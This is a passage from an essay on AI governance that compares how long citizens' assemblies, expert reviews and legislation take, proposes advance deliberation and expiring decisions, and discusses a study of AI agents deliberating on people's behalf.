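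Each company would lose less by waiting if inspectors trusted by all of them could confirm that the others were waiting too. This would lower d and leave more time for public deliberation. Governments can therefore reduce the urgency, although the United States would also need some assurance about China.

### Assemblies, reviews and laws

Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* gives average durations for citizen deliberation up to 2020. The table compares some of them with the durations of expert processes and legislation on AI. The expert figures are mostly proposed deadlines, so the work itself could take longer.

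| Process | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 47 weeks | 18.8 days of meetings |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 5 weeks | 4.1 days of meetings |
| Citizens' jury on consecutive days | Under 1 week | 3.4 days of meetings |
| Deliberative poll | Under 1 week | 1.6 days of meetings |
| Report by Sunstein's proposed AI commission | 90 days | A first report on the dangers of AI |
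| Hazard levels under Senator Kelly's framework | 6 months | Agencies' work after Congress acts |
| US framework for covered frontier models | About 2 months | Executive order to reported completion |
| EU AI Act | 40 months | Proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024 |

The times for citizens' deliberation don't include preparation. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that nearly half of the processes with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, and almost all needed at least five. With 12 weeks of preparation, an average jury takes about four months and an average assembly nearly 14. A rapid panel with five weeks of preparation and a few consecutive days of meetings could finish in six weeks. It would probably improve the decision less than a longer process would. But reducing the chance of error by only 5 percentage points would still justify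 the wait in the earlier example, even with a loss of 3 for each month of delay.

The average for full assemblies comes from only six cases, mostly about electoral systems and constitutions, so an assembly on a single AI question might need less time. Most of the 47 weeks pass between meetings. Organisers use some of the gaps to find experts and information that members have asked for, which would be hard to do overnight.

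Snohomish County, in Washington state, shows how long a local process on AI can take. The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* described a plan to send invitations in late February and hold three weekends of meetings in April and May. The assembly met in May and June, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. In July, more than four months after the invitations were due to go out, KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported that 29 residents had written 35 recommendations on the county's own use of AI. The county had no new rules yet, but council members would consider making the recommendations law.

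The EPFL AI Center published the Swiss assembly's final report about three months after the last meeting. In it, the participants said that AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics and called on the authorities to act "without delay".

AI companies release models faster than most of these processes can finish. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. A citizens' assembly of average length that first met that April would finish in March 2027. If Kornbluh is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a four-month panel now has to keep up with as much change as an eight-month panel once did.

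Legislation is slow too. ChatGPT appeared while European politicians were still negotiating the AI Act. Few people conclude from this that parliaments should stop making laws about AI, so slowness alone can't be a good reason to exclude citizens.

The time deliberation takes is a good reason not to ask citizens about every release. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, which studies democracy. By that checklist, an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if, among other things, it is purely technical, needs only a yes or no, or requires an immediate response. Whether to withdraw a model after someone reports a jailbreak may well need an immediate yes or no. But citizens could discuss how much risk of a blackout people should accept months before anyone finds the jailbreak.

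### Deliberating before the emergency

If a panel deliberates before a decision is due, nobody has to wait for it, and d is close to zero. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* proposes this for emergencies. Experts would diagnose a technical incident, and officials would respond quickly within limits that a citizens' assembly had helped set. An assembly would later review whether the officials had kept to those limits.

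In June 2026 officials had no agreed threshold for judging the report of a jailbreak in Fable 5. An assembly held the previous winter could have recommended one. It might have said that a demonstrated jailbreak justifies a two-week restriction if it gives attackers substantial help, and that a longer restriction requires independent tests. Officials could then have acted within three days, and Anthropic could have checked whether they followed the rule.

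A limit set in advance has to suit models that nobody has seen yet. A maximum yearly chance of a regional blackout would apply to almost any model, but a rule about one kind of hacking tool could become useless within months. Some emergencies will raise questions that no assembly thought to discuss, such as whether to name an encryption algorithm that an AI company has found to be weak.

A standing panel could take up such questions without first recruiting members. Toronto had one for city planning from 2015 to 2017. Its 28 members, chosen by lottery, had four days of training and then met for 11 full days over two years. German-speaking Belgium has a permanent council of 24 citizens who choose subjects and set up separate panels to discuss them. Mehr Demokratie's *How to use citizens' assemblies permanently* lists a similar combination among eight models collected by the OECD. *Leaping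 Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues for standing assemblies because existing representative institutions won't adapt well enough to AI.

A permanent panel can still be slow. Toronto's panel met about once every two months, which would be too slow for an urgent question about AI unless its members agreed to meet at short notice. Belgium's separate panels still need time to recruit members and hear evidence. Members of a standing panel would learn more about AI than other citizens, which should improve their judgment but make them less like the public. If they heard from the same officials and company scientists for two years, they might also come to share those advisers' mistakes. Replacing some members every few months would reduce that risk without losing all the trained members at once.

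### Decisions that expire

Experts can also decide at once if their decision expires unless someone else reviews and renews it. Suppose again that the experts are wrong 30 per cent of the time and a panel would reduce this to 22, but that the loss of 100 from a wrong decision builds up at 2 a month over 50 months. If the experts' decision is permanent, the expected loss is 30. If everyone waits four months for the panel, and each month of waiting loses 1, the expected loss is 26. If the experts decide now and the panel's decision replaces theirs after four months, the expected loss is about 23, because the panel can correct the experts' mistakes after four months.

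This works only if the first decision is reversible. If a company publishes a model's weights and the whole loss of 100 follows, a review four months later prevents none of it. A provisional restriction is usually easier to undo, but a small company might go bankrupt while its only product is off the market.

An expiry date can also become a formality. In 2001 the United States Congress set many of the Patriot Act's new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of 16 expiring provisions permanent in 2006. By then the agencies had used the powers for more than four years and could argue that they depended on these powers. A company that has built its business on a provisional permission will make a similar argument. The review should therefore come early, and the people who granted the permission should not decide whether to renew it.

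Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, applies a similar idea to public deliberation. She would have preferred several years of in-person meetings, but she doubts there is time. She therefore proposes that AI models question people around the world and produce an interim draft of principles for AI within months. Online discussions between people, with AI facilitators, would test and correct the draft. Local and national assemblies and a final global assembly could then confirm, change or replace it. If time turned out to be short, the public would at least have the interim draft.

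AI companies can already collect opinions at that speed. Landemore reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week in 2025. But the users did not hear one another's reasons, and people who don't use Claude were not included. Weinberg warns that using an AI system to process 50,000 responses in 48 hours might produce a tidy report but skip the careful review through which people come to understand each other's reasoning.

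### Letting AI agents deliberate

Another way to save time is to give each person an AI agent that takes part in the discussion for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, tested such agents with 746 Americans. The participants helped to divide budgets between priorities for AI policy. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and paying people for their data. Each participant tried three processes in random order and rated their satisfaction with each.

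| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Talked with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representative agent | Answered questions from an agent, which then joined the discussion | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered questions from an AI model, which then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred taking part themselves. On a questionnaire after each process, the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure was lower on other measures: about 58 per cent when participants compared the three processes side by side, and about 40 per cent in ratings made during the processes.

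Even direct discussion involved just one human, so the results don't show how agents compare with a discussion among citizens. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants were evenly split. Those who liked being represented often said the agent had described their priorities accurately, but some still had concerns, including one who wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

That complaint fits what Anthis and colleagues found in nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget when their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Speaking later and asking for specific percentages also increased their influence. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

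A second set of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's models, shows how much these instructions can matter. Having an agent in the discussion brought the final budget about 6.2 percentage points closer to what a simulated person wanted. Every ten extra words per message brought it 0.36 points closer. Going from 5 words to 100 would therefore add about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent. Changing an agent from very cooperative to very uncooperative would add about 3.1 points.

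Long messages and stubbornness don't make a view more likely to be right. People who knew how to instruct their agents would gain more influence than those who didn't, and participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more. If everyone chose less cooperative agents, the advantage might disappear, but deliberation might also lose much of the willingness to change position that it needs. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but haven't tested whether this helps.

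As with the citizens' assemblies, participants' satisfaction doesn't show that the decisions were good. The budgets had no agreed right answer, so the high ratings can't be used to estimate e0 − e1, the reduction in the chance of error. Agents may make t very small, but a quick process gains nothing in the formula if it leaves the chance of error unchanged.

It is also doubtful whether the agents preserve cognitive diversity. All the agents in the experiment with human participants ran on the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A thousand agents with different instructions may still overlook the same flaw in a policy if they share a model, just as ten copies of Ana all get stuck in the same place. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's default positions as they debated.

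Their experiment on rules for groups of AI agents gives some reason to worry. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed by the earliest point at which the discussion could end. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some actions. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, and in a policy from a discussion where they had no agent 69 per cent of the time. The agents therefore passed on some individual preferences, but the groups mostly reached similar conclusions. Since language models also played the people, the experiment can't show how much of the similarity came from the discussions.

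Using agents from several companies might help, but only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers could test this as Stasser and Titus tested students, by giving each of many people only some of the facts that favour the best option and checking whether their agents pool those facts.

The agents in the study asked each participant how to divide the budget, then asked two further questions. A hospital's network manager might answer all three without mentioning that her hospital takes six weeks to install a repair. If the agents then discussed a two-week head start for defenders, she wouldn't be there to object. An agent that went back to ask her about the plan would slow the discussion, but it could learn about the six-week delay before the group decided.
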